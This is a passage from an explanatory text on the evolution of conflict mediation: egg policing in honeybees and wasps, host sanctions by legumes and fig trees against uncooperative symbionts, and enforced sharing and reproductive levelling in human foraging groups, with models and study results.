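The experiment consisted of 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs were left (0.7 per cent), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent).

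*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that workers destroy far fewer of the queen's eggs when nobody has moved them. This matters because policing would be very wasteful if workers normally destroyed more than half of her eggs. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6 per cent of queen-laid eggs from the cells for males and 4.1 per cent from the cells for workers. Within three days, queens had replaced 85 per cent of the eggs removed from male cells and 61 per cent of those removed from worker cells. Most of the losses in the 1989 experiment therefore probably came from handling the eggs or putting them in a strange colony.

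### How many workers should try to lay

Eating an egg removes one nephew, but policing has a larger effect if it makes laying no longer worthwhile for workers. Measuring this effect requires knowing how many workers would lay without policing. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) calculated this number in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* for colonies whose output falls as more workers lay, because laying workers do little other work.

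Let r be a worker's relatedness to her sisters, which on this scale is the same as her relatedness to their sons. In a large colony without policing, a worker that lays replaces a nephew with a son and gains 1 − r. A worker that works lets the colony raise more nephews and more sisters as new queens, which together are worth 2r. If each laying worker reduces output by the same amount, the colony settles at a ratio of 1 − r laying workers to 2r working ones. The share that lays is then

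(1 − r)/(1 + r).

The share of workers that lay eggs is 14 per cent if the queen has one mate, 33 per cent if she has two and 54 per cent if she has ten. A colony without a queen raises only males, so working is worth r instead of 2r, and the share that lays is 1 − r. The herders in Frank's model also reach a competitiveness of 1 − r when nobody polices.

Policing lowers these shares because a laying worker has fewer surviving sons but still does less work. Above a critical level of policing, no worker should lay. By the model's formula, a colony of 3,000 workers with an r of 0.3, whose queen lays 30 times as many male eggs as a laying worker does, reaches this level when workers eat about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs. The critical level is higher in larger colonies, where one worker's labour matters less.

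### Comparing ten species

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether policing deters workers from laying eggs in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They measured the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs. In the 1989 honeybee experiment, for example, effectiveness was 1 − 0.007/0.45, or about 98.5 per cent.

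For species without such experiments, researchers compared the share of workers' sons among male eggs with the share among older males. If workers' sons make up half of the male eggs but few of the adult males, they were removed before adulthood. The two methods agreed well in the four species that had both kinds of data. Researchers dissected workers and counted those with active ovaries to find out how many were trying to lay.

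| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

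Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). The result held when the analysis accounted for the species' shared ancestry.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks found a correlation of +0.82 between relatedness and the share of workers with active ovaries. If workers held back to help close relatives, the correlation should be negative. A positive one makes sense if policing is the main restraint, because workers have more reason to police where relatedness is low. The hornet and the tree wasp also help to separate the two explanations, because they have the same relatedness but the hornet has more effective policing and fewer workers that try to lay.

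Kinship still has an effect. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers had active ovaries in species with higher relatedness (−0.79). Workers have a strong reason to keep functional ovaries in case the colony loses its queen. *Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Honey Bee Workers with Varying Life Expectancies* (2025) puts the chance that a young honeybee queen dies on her mating flight at 14 to 35 per cent. If the colony cannot replace her, laying male eggs is the workers' last chance to reproduce.

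Without policing, it is hard to explain why so few honeybee workers lay eggs. Kinship alone would lead more than half of the workers to lay eggs, but only about one in 1,400 has active ovaries when the queen is present.

Still, a comparison of species cannot show that policing caused the restraint. Police might catch a larger share of eggs where there are few, and a third factor, such as colony size, could affect both policing and laying. Ten species is also a small sample, and the paper wasp differs so much from the rest that it probably strongly influences the result.

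Queen pheromones are chemical signals that a queen gives off. In *Age and QMP exposure affect the nutritional preferences of caged Apis mellifera*, Bracuti, Hudson and colleagues (2026) describe one that prevents workers' ovaries from becoming active and note that several other compounds have the same effect. Wenseleers and colleagues think that workers use the queen's pheromone as a sign that she is present and respond in their own interest. On this view, the pheromone and policing are compatible explanations, because the pheromone explains how a worker's ovaries stay inactive and policing explains why workers evolved to respond to it.

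### Policing for the sake of the colony

Workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, such as the European hornet, even though these workers are more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers. They may do so because policing makes the colony more efficient. Wenseleers and colleagues cite three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers produced only 50 to 75 per cent as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. The loss of the queen may account for part of this difference.

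Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the two explanations on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, using genetic data to identify the mothers of males. If policing depends on relatedness, workers' sons should be common where the queen has mated once and rare where she has mated many times. The efficiency explanation predicts no such pattern.

Hammond and Keller found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons (P = 0.13), and the trend was opposite to the one predicted. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers, but in 30 of these they produced less than 10 per cent of the males. The study had enough data to detect a strong effect but could have missed a weak one. Hammond and Keller concluded that relatedness matters less than the harm done by worker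 reproduction, though the two may work together.

Olejarz and colleagues point out that queens may produce most of the males because workers rarely try to lay, so a low number of workers' sons doesn't show that workers police. Closely related workers may also refrain from laying for the colony's sake, which would hide the pattern that the relatedness explanation predicts.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks later compared more than 100 species and found that lower relatedness went with more policing and fewer sons produced by workers. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues describe this result in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (2011), but warn that groups of species whose queens mate more often may also differ in many other ways.

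Olejarz and colleagues object, more basically, that the relatedness explanation is hard to refute. By 2016, biologists had found policing in every species they had studied whose queens mate several times, but in only about 20 per cent of those whose queens mate once. They counted the first group as evidence for the explanation and attributed policing in the second to other causes, such as efficiency. A species whose queens mate several times but whose workers don't police would still count strongly against the explanation.

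Foster and Ratnieks (2001) argue that conflict over the colony's sex ratio, like efficiency, can favour policing. When the queen has mated once, workers are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, so they may gain by killing males at the egg stage, when replacing them takes few resources.

### How much efficiency matters

Olejarz and colleagues also calculated how much policing would have to change a colony's output to overturn the relatedness rule. When the queen has mated with two males, a worker is equally related to her brothers and nephews, so a mutation for policing spreads if it raises output even slightly and fails if it lowers it.

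If the queen mates once, policing can evolve only if it raises colony output enough to make up for the workers' loss of nephews. Suppose the queen produces 99 per cent of the males when half the workers police, and all of them when every worker polices. If output rises in proportion to the number of police, the formula for a dominant mutation gives a required total gain of only about 0.25 per cent. If the queen mates with three males, similarly small losses of output can prevent policing from evolving.

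These thresholds are low because half of the workers can do nearly all the policing in this example. If the queen produced only 75 per cent of the males when half of the workers policed, the gain would have to be about 7 per cent. Whether efficiency outweighs relatedness in a real species therefore depends on how well partial policing works and how it affects output. Biologists have few reliable measurements of the effect on output.

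Comparing colonies of one species avoids many of the differences between species. In 2000, a study of nine Saxon wasp colonies suggested that workers eat each other's eggs only if their queen has mated with several males. Bonckaert and colleagues examined 23 colonies in Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen, and found no link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons.

The proportion of males that were workers' sons varied instead with how far the nest had developed and where in it the males grew up. On average, workers' sons made up 57 per cent of the males in small cells but 10 per cent of those in large cells. The chemicals on workers' bodies did not vary more in colonies with more fathers, so workers probably could not tell how often their queen had mated. These findings count against the idea that wasps adjust their policing to how often their own queen has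 mated. They provide less evidence about whether a species evolves more policing when its queens usually mate many times.

### Workers that escape the police

In a few honeybee colonies, which biologists call anarchistic, many sons of workers survive even though the queen is present. In *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000) put eggs from anarchistic workers, ordinary workers and queens into both normal and anarchistic colonies. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs survived more than two hours. The anarchistic workers' eggs survived much better, in some trials as well as the queens' eggs.

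Workers probably recognise a queen's eggs by a pheromone that she leaves on them. The eggs of anarchistic workers were harder to detect, perhaps because they carry something similar. Anarchistic colonies also policed less strictly, sparing more of the eggs laid by ordinary workers.

*Development and behaviour of anarchistic honeybees* describes a line in which about 5 per cent of workers lay eggs. Researchers moved day-old workers from this line into other colonies. Of these workers, 9.1 per cent developed active ovaries in anarchistic colonies, compared with 0.7 per cent in normal colonies. This is evidence that other colony members affect whether a worker becomes fertile, and it is more direct than a comparison of species. But the effect arose within a single generation, so it can't show how restraint evolved. It might also involve aggression or pheromones as well as egg-eating.

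Policing can also weaken as ants are exposed to worker-laid eggs. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024), groups of ants without a queen at first destroyed all but 4 per cent of the worker-laid eggs they received within a day. After nine weeks of contact with such eggs, 77 per cent survived. Survival rose to only 24 per cent in groups that had received queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent in groups that had received none. If the same happens in normal colonies, a few eggs that escape policing could help later ones survive.

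Honeybee workers also lay eggs when the old queen has left to found another colony and the new queen isn't ready. Science News' *Rebel honeybee workers lay eggs when their queen is away* reports that these workers are more likely to enter other colonies to reproduce.

The Cape honeybee of South Africa is a more serious case. Its workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, and some enter the colonies of other honeybees and lay eggs that escape policing. A lineage of these workers can spread from colony to colony without a queen of its own. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) compares these parasites to the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils, whose cells spread from one animal to another. In both cases, the invaders are related closely enough to their hosts to get past defences that would stop more distant relatives.

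Cape workers nevertheless police one another in their own colonies. The relatedness rule can't explain this, because a worker's daughter is nearly a genetic copy of her mother, so she is about as closely related to the other workers as the queen's daughters are. Wenseleers and colleagues conclude from cases like this that policing must have other benefits, such as a more productive colony.

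## Host sanctions against symbionts that do not contribute

Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs are at least half-sisters, but a soybean plant is unrelated to the bacteria in its roots. Even so, the bacteria spend a lot of energy making nitrogen compounds that the plant uses.

Soybeans, peas and other legumes house these bacteria, called rhizobia, in nodules, which are small lumps on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, and the plant supplies them with carbon compounds in return. When a nodule dies, some of its bacteria go back into the soil and can infect other plants.

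Each nodule usually holds the descendants of a single bacterium, but a plant has many nodules and usually hosts several strains. A strain that fixes little nitrogen can put the energy it saves into its own growth while the other strains keep the plant healthy. The strain doesn't depend on its host's offspring either, because young legumes get their bacteria from the soil, not the parent plant. Peas can't keep such strains out, since the bacteria enter the root before they start to fix nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* notes that ineffective strains are common in at least some situations.

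What a plant can do is give less to nodules that return little. Biologists call this a sanction.

### How sanctions favour nitrogen fixation

In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) modelled plants that supply more resources to the nodules that fix more nitrogen, and found that the plants themselves benefit. Suppose a plant has ten units of carbon to divide between two nodules. One returns a unit of nitrogen for each unit of carbon, and the other returns 0.3. An even split brings in 6.5 units of nitrogen, while giving eight units of carbon to the better nodule and two to the other brings in 8.6.

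A simplified model shows what this does to the bacteria. Let x be the share of its carbon that a strain spends on fixing nitrogen, and x̄ the average for all the bacteria on the plant. The plant's total carbon supply grows in proportion to x̄. Each nodule gets a portion that depends on (x/x̄)^h, where h is the strength of the plant's response. If h is 0, all nodules get the same. If h is 1, a nodule that fixes half as much as the average gets half as much carbon, and if h is 2, it gets a quarter. The strain's fitness is

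w = (1 − x) x̄ (x/x̄)^h.

As in Frank's policing model, we can find the equilibrium by following a small mutation.

1. A mutant spends ε more on fixation, so its own growth falls by a proportion ε/(1 − x).
2. Its relatedness to all the bacteria on the plant is r, so x̄ rises by rε and the plant's carbon supply by a proportion rε/x.
3. Its nodules' portion of that supply rises by a proportion h(1 − r)ε/x.
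4. Fixation stops changing when the gains equal the loss, which happens when x/(1 − x) = r + h(1 − r).

The table shows the result for a plant with ten equally common, unrelated strains, so r is 0.1.

| Strength of the plant's response, h | Carbon spent on fixation | Fitness of the bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.23 |

A strain that was alone on the plant would spend 50 per cent on fixation whatever the plant did, because that is best for its own growth. Ten strains reach the same level when the plant responds in proportion to what each nodule fixes. A moderate sanction therefore triples the fitness of the average bacterium. A stronger sanction gives the plant more nitrogen but leaves the bacteria slightly worse off.

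### Soybeans in argon

In 2003 Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and colleagues tested whether soybeans impose such sanctions. They used a single normal strain of rhizobia and replaced the air around some of the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only traces of nitrogen. They estimated that this cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. They used one strain because two strains can differ in many ways besides how much nitrogen they fix, which would have made a comparison between them ambiguous.

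They did this at three scales.

- For whole plants, they compared 11 pairs, one plant of each pair in air and the other in argon, and counted the bacteria after three months.
- For half root systems, they divided the roots of 12 plants between two chambers, one with each gas, for five weeks.
- For single nodules, they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant in small gas chambers for ten days, and repeated this six times.

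At all three scales, nodules in air ended up with more bacteria. Being unable to fix nitrogen cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. About twice as many bacteria escaped from the roots in air into the surrounding sand or water, and those bacteria also survived better over five months in sand.

The two smaller scales provide the better evidence. A whole plant in argon is short of nitrogen, so its bacteria might do badly simply because their host is weak. But when one plant has nodules of both kinds, a weak host can't explain why only one kind does badly. It is also unlikely that the bacteria ran out of nitrogen for their own growth, because the team calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days.

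The plants seem to have restricted the nodules' oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, the nodules in argon let less oxygen through and contained less of it. A carbon shortage would have raised the oxygen level inside, because starved bacteria use less oxygen.

Kiers (2006) later let rhizobia fix about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 per cent of the nitrogen they could. Rhizobia that fixed less did worse, so the sanction is graded.

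Not every experiment has found sanctions. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports no sign of a sanction in the number of living bacteria in the nodules when soybeans were given both a normal strain and a mutant that could not fix nitrogen. Timing might explain some of these results. In peas, poor nodules are already smaller after 28 days, but the number of bacteria that can reproduce collapses only by day 56.

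### Fig wasps without pollen

Fig trees depend on tiny wasps for pollination. A female wasp crawls into a fig, a hollow cluster of flowers, and lays eggs in some flowers and pollinates others. Her daughters pick up pollen and fly to another tree. In some species, pollen sticks to the wasps as they leave. In others, the wasps have to collect it, store it in special pockets and spread it on the flowers, which takes 2 to 5 per cent of their time inside the new fig. A wasp that skips this work can still lay eggs.

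In *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, Jandér and Herre (2010) studied six fig species in Panama. They produced wasps without pollen by removing the male flowers from figs before the females emerged, then put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each test fig. A tree could reduce the number of offspring a wasp had by dropping the fig, which kills all the larvae, or by letting fewer larvae develop in figs that it kept. Jandér and Herre also caught thousands of wild wasps and checked them for pollen.

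| Fig species | How wasps pollinate | Offspring of a wasp without pollen, compared with one that carries it | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ficus citrifolia* | actively | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaefolia* | actively | 16% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | actively | 44% | 1.0% |
| *F. popenoei* | actively | 67% | 5.0% |
| *F. maxima* and *F. insipida* | passively | no significant difference | 0 |

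Across the four species with active pollination, wasps without pollen were rarer where sanctions were stronger (correlation −0.996), but four species is a very small sample. Nobody knew whether wild wasps inherit the lack of pollen or gain anything from it.

The experiment probably also overestimates the risk to a cheater in *F. popenoei*. Only about 7 per cent of its wasps enter a fig alone, compared with 52 per cent in *F. citrifolia*. A wasp without pollen that shares a fig can benefit from the other wasps' pollination, at least if the tree responds to the fig as a whole.

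### Why a host would do this

Frank compares hosts that control their symbionts to people who domesticate animals. He distinguishes two ways a host can reduce competition among its symbionts, and the two bring benefits at different times.

A host can block symbiont behaviour that harms it. For example, symbionts may compete to reach the tissues from which they can pass to new hosts, and their movements can disrupt the host's development. A host that stops these movements benefits immediately.

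Alternatively, a host can equalise its symbionts' chances, for instance by passing them on at random. Competing then no longer helps a symbiont, so over many generations symbionts should evolve to compete less and perhaps to put the resources they save into helping the host. But the host gets no benefit until the symbionts change.

Suppose that equalising reduces a host's offspring by 1 per cent each generation and that, after 20 generations, tamer symbionts raise output by a tenth. If all hosts get their symbionts from a common pool, hosts that never equalised get the same benefit. By then, the number of equalisers relative to other hosts has fallen by 18 per cent. The trait can spread only if the benefit stays with the hosts that equalise. This could happen if related hosts share symbionts for a long time and compete as a group with other groups of hosts.

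Legume sanctions work in the first way. A plant that moves carbon from a nodule that fixes little nitrogen to one that fixes more gets more nitrogen in the same season. The plant also leaves better bacteria in the soil, but neighbouring plants can use them too, so this later benefit does little to explain why sanctions evolved.

### Whether plants evolved to punish

A plant might cut off a poor nodule even if no bacterium had ever cheated, if doing so saves carbon straight away. Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) reports this objection from a team led by the economist E. Glen Weyl, which applied the theory of employment contracts to symbioses. The team distinguished sanctions from partner fidelity feedback. It took sanctions to be costly punishments that hosts evolved to deter cheats. In partner fidelity feedback, a healthy host automatically gives more back to the symbionts that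 help it, and it treats a cheat "like any other environmental setback", such as a patch of bad soil. The team concluded that costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch and that partner fidelity feedback explained the evidence better.

The argon experiment can't show whether soybeans evolved to punish cheats or simply respond to poor returns. Its bacteria were not cheats, because they had no nitrogen to fix, but the soybeans still cut their supplies. We would expect this from a plant that responds to a poor return whatever the cause. But a plant that had evolved to punish cheats might do the same, since it may be unable to tell why a nodule returns so little. Evidence of punishment would be a plant that cuts a nodule's supplies by more than the plant's immediate benefit can justify.

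All six fig species studied drop figs that receive neither wasps nor pollen, but only the species whose wasps have to work at pollination also penalise wasps that bring no pollen. This suggests that the temptation to cheat influenced the trees' response. However, the two species without sanctions belong to the same old lineage, so they may also differ from the rest in other ways. Jandér and Herre think that the sanction is a modified form of the ordinary dropping of unpollinated flowers, and that its immediate benefit is to direct resources to the figs that benefit the tree most.

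Many biologists now take a similar middle position. Jandér (2016) writes that sanctions often use mechanisms that hosts already had. *Economic game theory mutualism and cooperation* calls these mechanisms pre-adaptations, traits that evolved for one purpose and later served another.

Feedback alone can sometimes sustain cooperation. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025), a plant and a root fungus keep cooperating without sanctions, because whatever helps one grow gives it more to trade with the other. But that feedback is one-to-one, which corresponds to an r of 1 in the formula above, where sanctions make no difference. With ten strains on a plant, each gets back only a tenth of the extra growth it causes. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (2022) includes the same dilution by making the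 feedback a symbiont receives depend on relatedness.

Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, reject another explanation, that active nodules draw in more carbon simply because they use more. Such a mechanism would reward any strain that used a lot of energy, even one that used it all for its own reproduction, and they consider it inconsistent with earlier experiments. Their argument counts against a purely passive flow of carbon, but it doesn't show that the plant's response evolved because of cheats.

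A bacterial strain that fixes less nitrogen leaves fewer descendants whatever the origin of the host's response, so the response is a conflict mediator even if it first evolved to save carbon. The origin matters more for predicting how the host will evolve. If the response evolved only because it uses carbon efficiently, the plant will not necessarily become stricter when cheats become more common.

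### Two strains in one nodule

A host that sanctions a whole nodule can't single out a cheat that shares it with a cooperator. Shared nodules can make up more than 20 per cent of the total, and *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that they are common in wild lupines.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, examined 21 pea nodules that contained both a normal strain and a mutant that fixed no nitrogen. Some bacteria in pea nodules swell, fix nitrogen and never reproduce, while others stay small and can return to the soil. If peas could pick out the mutant within a shared nodule, it should have had fewer swollen bacteria than the normal strain. The strains did not differ significantly in this respect, and plant cells containing either strain broke down at the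 same time. Shared nodules had fewer swollen bacteria than nodules with only the normal strain, but more than nodules with only the mutant.

The team concludes that sharing a nodule is not a particularly good way for a cheat to escape sanctions, because the host sanctions the whole nodule. But the mutant had significantly more of the small, reproducing bacteria than the normal strain in the same nodule. Cheats seem to have an advantage inside shared nodules, while nodules with many cheats do worse than others. This is the usual conflict between selection within and between groups, and the balance depends on how often strains share nodules.

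Some other legumes may sanction more precisely. Researchers have seen cells with ineffective bacteria die early in *Lotus*, *Acmispon* and *Mimosa*, though a study of soybeans found no chemical difference between the cells of the two strains. Precision may also have a drawback, since *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) finds that sanctions in shared nodules trade off with a plant's defences against its enemies.

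### How common cheats are

In 2013 Megan Frederickson, a biologist on Weyl's team, argued that cheats are too uncommon in figs, yuccas and legumes to have caused sanctions to evolve. The wild fig wasps fit her description, since at most 5 per cent of them lacked pollen. But effective sanctions would also make cheats rare, so their rarity today is weak evidence of how common they were when sanctions evolved. And in legumes, strains that fix little or no nitrogen are widespread in some soils, although a strain that does badly on one host may be a poor match for that plant rather than a cheat.

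Sanctions haven't removed these strains from legumes, and Underwood and Poole found one likely reason. They gave peas a normal strain and one that fixed 43 per cent as much nitrogen, in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. When the poor strain occupied few nodules, those nodules stayed small. The more nodules it occupied, the larger they grew, until they were almost as large as the good ones. A plant with mostly poor nodules can't get enough nitrogen from the few good ones, so it has to keep feeding the poor ones too.

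The team also divided each pea plant's roots between two pots. The poor strain's nodules were equally small whether the good strain was in the same pot or only in the other one, so peas compare nodules across the whole root system. The peas sanctioned even a strain that fixed 67 per cent as much nitrogen as the best one, but only when the best one was present. Farmers who add good rhizobia to their soil may therefore see little benefit if local strains still fill most of the nodules.

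### One host and many bacteria

A legume receives all the extra nitrogen that its sanctions bring in and, unlike an animal that polices its neighbours, doesn't compete with the symbionts it restrains. Second-order free riding is not a problem within a plant because there is only one host.

One large host controls what all the bacteria need and selects among them by what they return, so the bacteria don't have to restrain one another or even interact. Sanctions can therefore work between species that share no genes, but they favour whatever benefits the host, even beyond the point that is best for the bacteria. The host's power depends on having an alternative, which a pea plant lacks if all its nodules contain the same poor strain.

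## Enforced sharing and reproductive levelling in human groups

Members of a foraging band have to restrain one another because they have no host to ration them, as a pea plant rations its bacteria. Many foraging peoples do this through rules about sharing. Reproductive levelling is any practice that shrinks the differences in fitness within a group. If a hunter has to give most of a kill to other families, the best hunter's children eat little better than the worst hunter's. Monogamy keeps a few men from fathering most of the children, and consensus decisions and ridicule keep would-be bosses from taking the best of everything. These practices need not reduce the total number of children the group raises.

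### Sharing in the two groups of ten

Suppose that the members of each group in the Price equation example pool a fraction τ of what they have and divide the pool equally. A member keeps 1 − τ of its own output and receives τ times the group's average. The average stays the same, but a cooperator's disadvantage within its group falls from C to (1 − τ)C. Since a group of cooperators still outproduces a group of defectors by B − C, cooperation increases when

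F/(1 − F) > (1 − τ)C/(B − C).

In the example, B is 2 and C is 0.4. If members of the group with 8 cooperators pool half of their output, a defector's number of offspring falls from 2.6 to 2.44, and a cooperator's rises from 2.2 to 2.24. The table compares this pooling with the fine on defectors.

| | Neither | Half of output shared | Fine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
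| Between-group part | +0.080 | +0.080 | +0.095 |
| Within-group part | −0.036 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| Total change in the share of cooperators | +0.044 | +0.062 | +0.076 |
| F needed | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The fine raises the share of cooperators faster than sharing does, but only by destroying offspring. The population produces 36 offspring with sharing, including 20.2 cooperators, and 34 with the fine, including 19.6 cooperators.

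Sharing makes a cooperator's neighbours bear part of its cost. A defector therefore gains 1.8 instead of 2 when the proportion of cooperators around it rises from zero to one. Hamilton's rule becomes 1.8r > 0.2, which gives the same threshold of 0.11.

### Foraging groups that compete for land

The economist Samuel Bowles used this idea to ask whether competition between early human groups could have spread a gene for altruism. His paper *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006) assumes that every territory is full, so a helpful group can grow only by taking another group's land.

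1. In each generation, a group faces a contest with probability κ. The contest may be a war or a natural disaster. A group that fails dies out, and a group that survives takes over a vacated site and doubles in size.
2. If a group survives a contest with probability S, its expected size in the next generation is 1 − κ + 2κS.
3. Let v be the difference in S between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. The between-group gain is then 2κv.
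4. With sharing, the within-group loss is (1 − τ)C.

In large groups, cooperation therefore increases when

F/(1 − F) > (1 − τ)C/(2κv).

In a group of n members, a cooperator also gets back 1/n of what it adds, which lowers the threshold.

Bowles then estimated F, n and τ. The 13 genetic estimates of F that he collected for recent foraging populations ranged from 0.007 among the !Kung of southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberians, with a median of 0.076. He set n at 32, the number of breeding adults in a coalition of five typical bands. He based τ on food sharing. Among the Ache of Paraguay, people outside the hunter's or gatherer's close family eat about 77 per cent of the calories, and the average for five foraging peoples is about the same. He lowered this to two thirds because researchers are more likely to measure sharing where people share a lot. Food is only one influence on how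 many children a person raises, so the true levelling of reproduction could be weaker.

Bowles estimated the contest rate from small wars because foragers seldom wipe one another out. In five foraging societies, groups gained or lost about 15 per cent of their territory per generation. If population follows territory, winners grow to 1.15 times their size and losers shrink to 0.85. This difference of 0.3 has the same long-run effect as one contest about every seven generations in which one group doubles and the other is destroyed. Counting war deaths as well would raise the rate to one contest every five generations. No data exist for v, so he tried two values. At the lower value, 0.5, a group of cooperators survives three contests in four and a group of defectors survives one in four.

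The next table uses his formula with this lower value and an F of 0.076. It shows the largest percentage of basic fitness that a member could lose by cooperating if cooperation is still to spread.

| Share of output pooled, τ | Groups of 32 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| One third | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Two thirds | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Pooling two thirds of resources triples the largest loss of fitness to altruists at which altruism can still evolve. Bowles concluded that competition between groups probably helped altruism to evolve if levelling was substantial, but probably did not if levelling was absent. In experiments with flies, bacteria and yeast, most mutations changed fitness by 2 per cent or less, so even the limit without sharing is not trivial. However, fighting armed neighbours for the band could easily reduce a fighter's fitness by more than this limit.

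### Sharing that evolves along with altruism

Bowles's formula takes the sharing as given, but an earlier model by Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, let it evolve. They simulated 20 groups of about 20 people, beginning with no altruists and no institutions. Everyone had a basic income of 10 units, and an altruist gave up 1 unit to give a partner 2, so defectors had about 10 per cent more offspring. One person in five moved to another group each generation. Each group had a one-in-four chance of entering a war, which the group with the higher total payoff won. The winners killed the losers, filled their site with copies of themselves and split at random into two groups.

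Besides sharing, groups could evolve segmentation, in which a fraction s of a member's interactions were with its own type. With both institutions, an altruist's disadvantage within its group was (1 − τ)(C − sB). Each institution reduced this disadvantage less when the other was strong. New members adopted the institutions of the group they joined, and these institutions changed slightly at random in every generation.

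The institutions lowered a group's average payoff by ½(s² + τ²), so full sharing lowered it by half a unit, half of what full cooperation added. The model includes this reduction partly because sharing weakens the incentive to produce. A hunter in a group of 32 that pools two thirds of its food keeps only about 35 per cent of any extra meat.

| | No institutions | Both institutions |
|---|---|---|
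| Average share of altruists | 6% | 52% |
| Strength of selection against altruists within groups | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Largest group size with a majority of altruists | about 8 | about 22 |
| Highest migration rate with a majority of altruists | 13% | 21% |

When only one institution could evolve, selection against altruists within groups was 0.080 with sharing and 0.063 with segmentation, so segmentation protected altruists better. The institutions also depended on altruists. Neither evolved when the team kept altruists out of the population, because each then made groups lose their wars without bringing any benefit.

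For the same reason, the institutions tended to decay after they succeeded. Once most people were altruists, groups with less sharing had higher payoffs and won more wars. Sharing declined, defectors spread, and altruism collapsed. It did not recover until the institutions rose again by chance. The switch in the bacterial mats seems to have decayed in a similar way.

The results also depended on frequent war. In a run where the rate of conflict varied, altruism crashed during long periods of peace. Altruism may also have spread too slowly in the model. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, it took 17,000 to 26,000 generations to become common, or more than 400,000 years at 25 years per generation. The team wanted to explain what happened in the first 90,000 years of modern human existence. Altruism would become common sooner in a population with many more than 20 groups.

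### Enforced equality among foragers

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had made a similar argument from ethnography. Boehm (1999), in *The Natural Selection of Altruistic Traits*, proposes that a "political revolution" in the Stone Age turned human bands into moral communities that insisted on equality. He thinks this changed selection by reducing the differences between members of a band, increasing the differences between bands, and removing most of what free riders could gain. When everyone goes along with what the band has agreed, people within a band behave alike, so the remaining differences lie between bands.

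Boehm describes bands in which the best hunters willingly provide meat for everyone and unrelated families divide it with little bickering. Bands enforce this sharing with sanctions against selfish members, which range from ridicule and ostracism to expulsion and execution. They also use praise. When Boehm surveyed what people in egalitarian societies said about their leaders, they mentioned generosity far more often than stinginess. He suspects that ethnographers have neglected praise because punishments make better stories.

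The survey covered only societies that were already egalitarian, so it can show how people maintain equality but not how common enforced equality was among early humans. Living foragers may also be a poor guide to ancient ones. Many now live on unproductive land, while some of their ancestors lived on rich coasts, where people may have been more settled and more polygynous. More polygyny would mean less reproductive levelling, but these people may also have married within their own group more often, which would have raised F. It's therefore hard to say whether using modern foragers helps or hurts Bowles's case.

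### Whether genes differ enough between groups

Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011) made the most direct challenge to Bowles's F of 0.076 in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*. They objected that most of the groups used to calculate it lived too far apart to have fought each other. Some of the estimates also came from the Y chromosome or mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from only one parent. Such estimates can be misleading about other genes when mostly men or mostly women move between groups.

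The team instead used ordinary chromosomes and compared only groups on the same land mass and within 500 kilometres of each other. They extracted chimpanzee DNA from the droppings of 486 animals and compared groups up to 20 kilometres apart.

| Pairs of groups | Number of pairs | Mean F | Pairs with F of at least 0.022 | Pairs with F of at least 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 253 | 0.005 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
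| Foragers from different language families | 14 | 0.013 | 0% | 0% |
| Farmers and herders | 539 | 0.015 | 23.6% | 0.2% |
| Chimpanzees | 25 | 0.014 | 8.0% | 0% |

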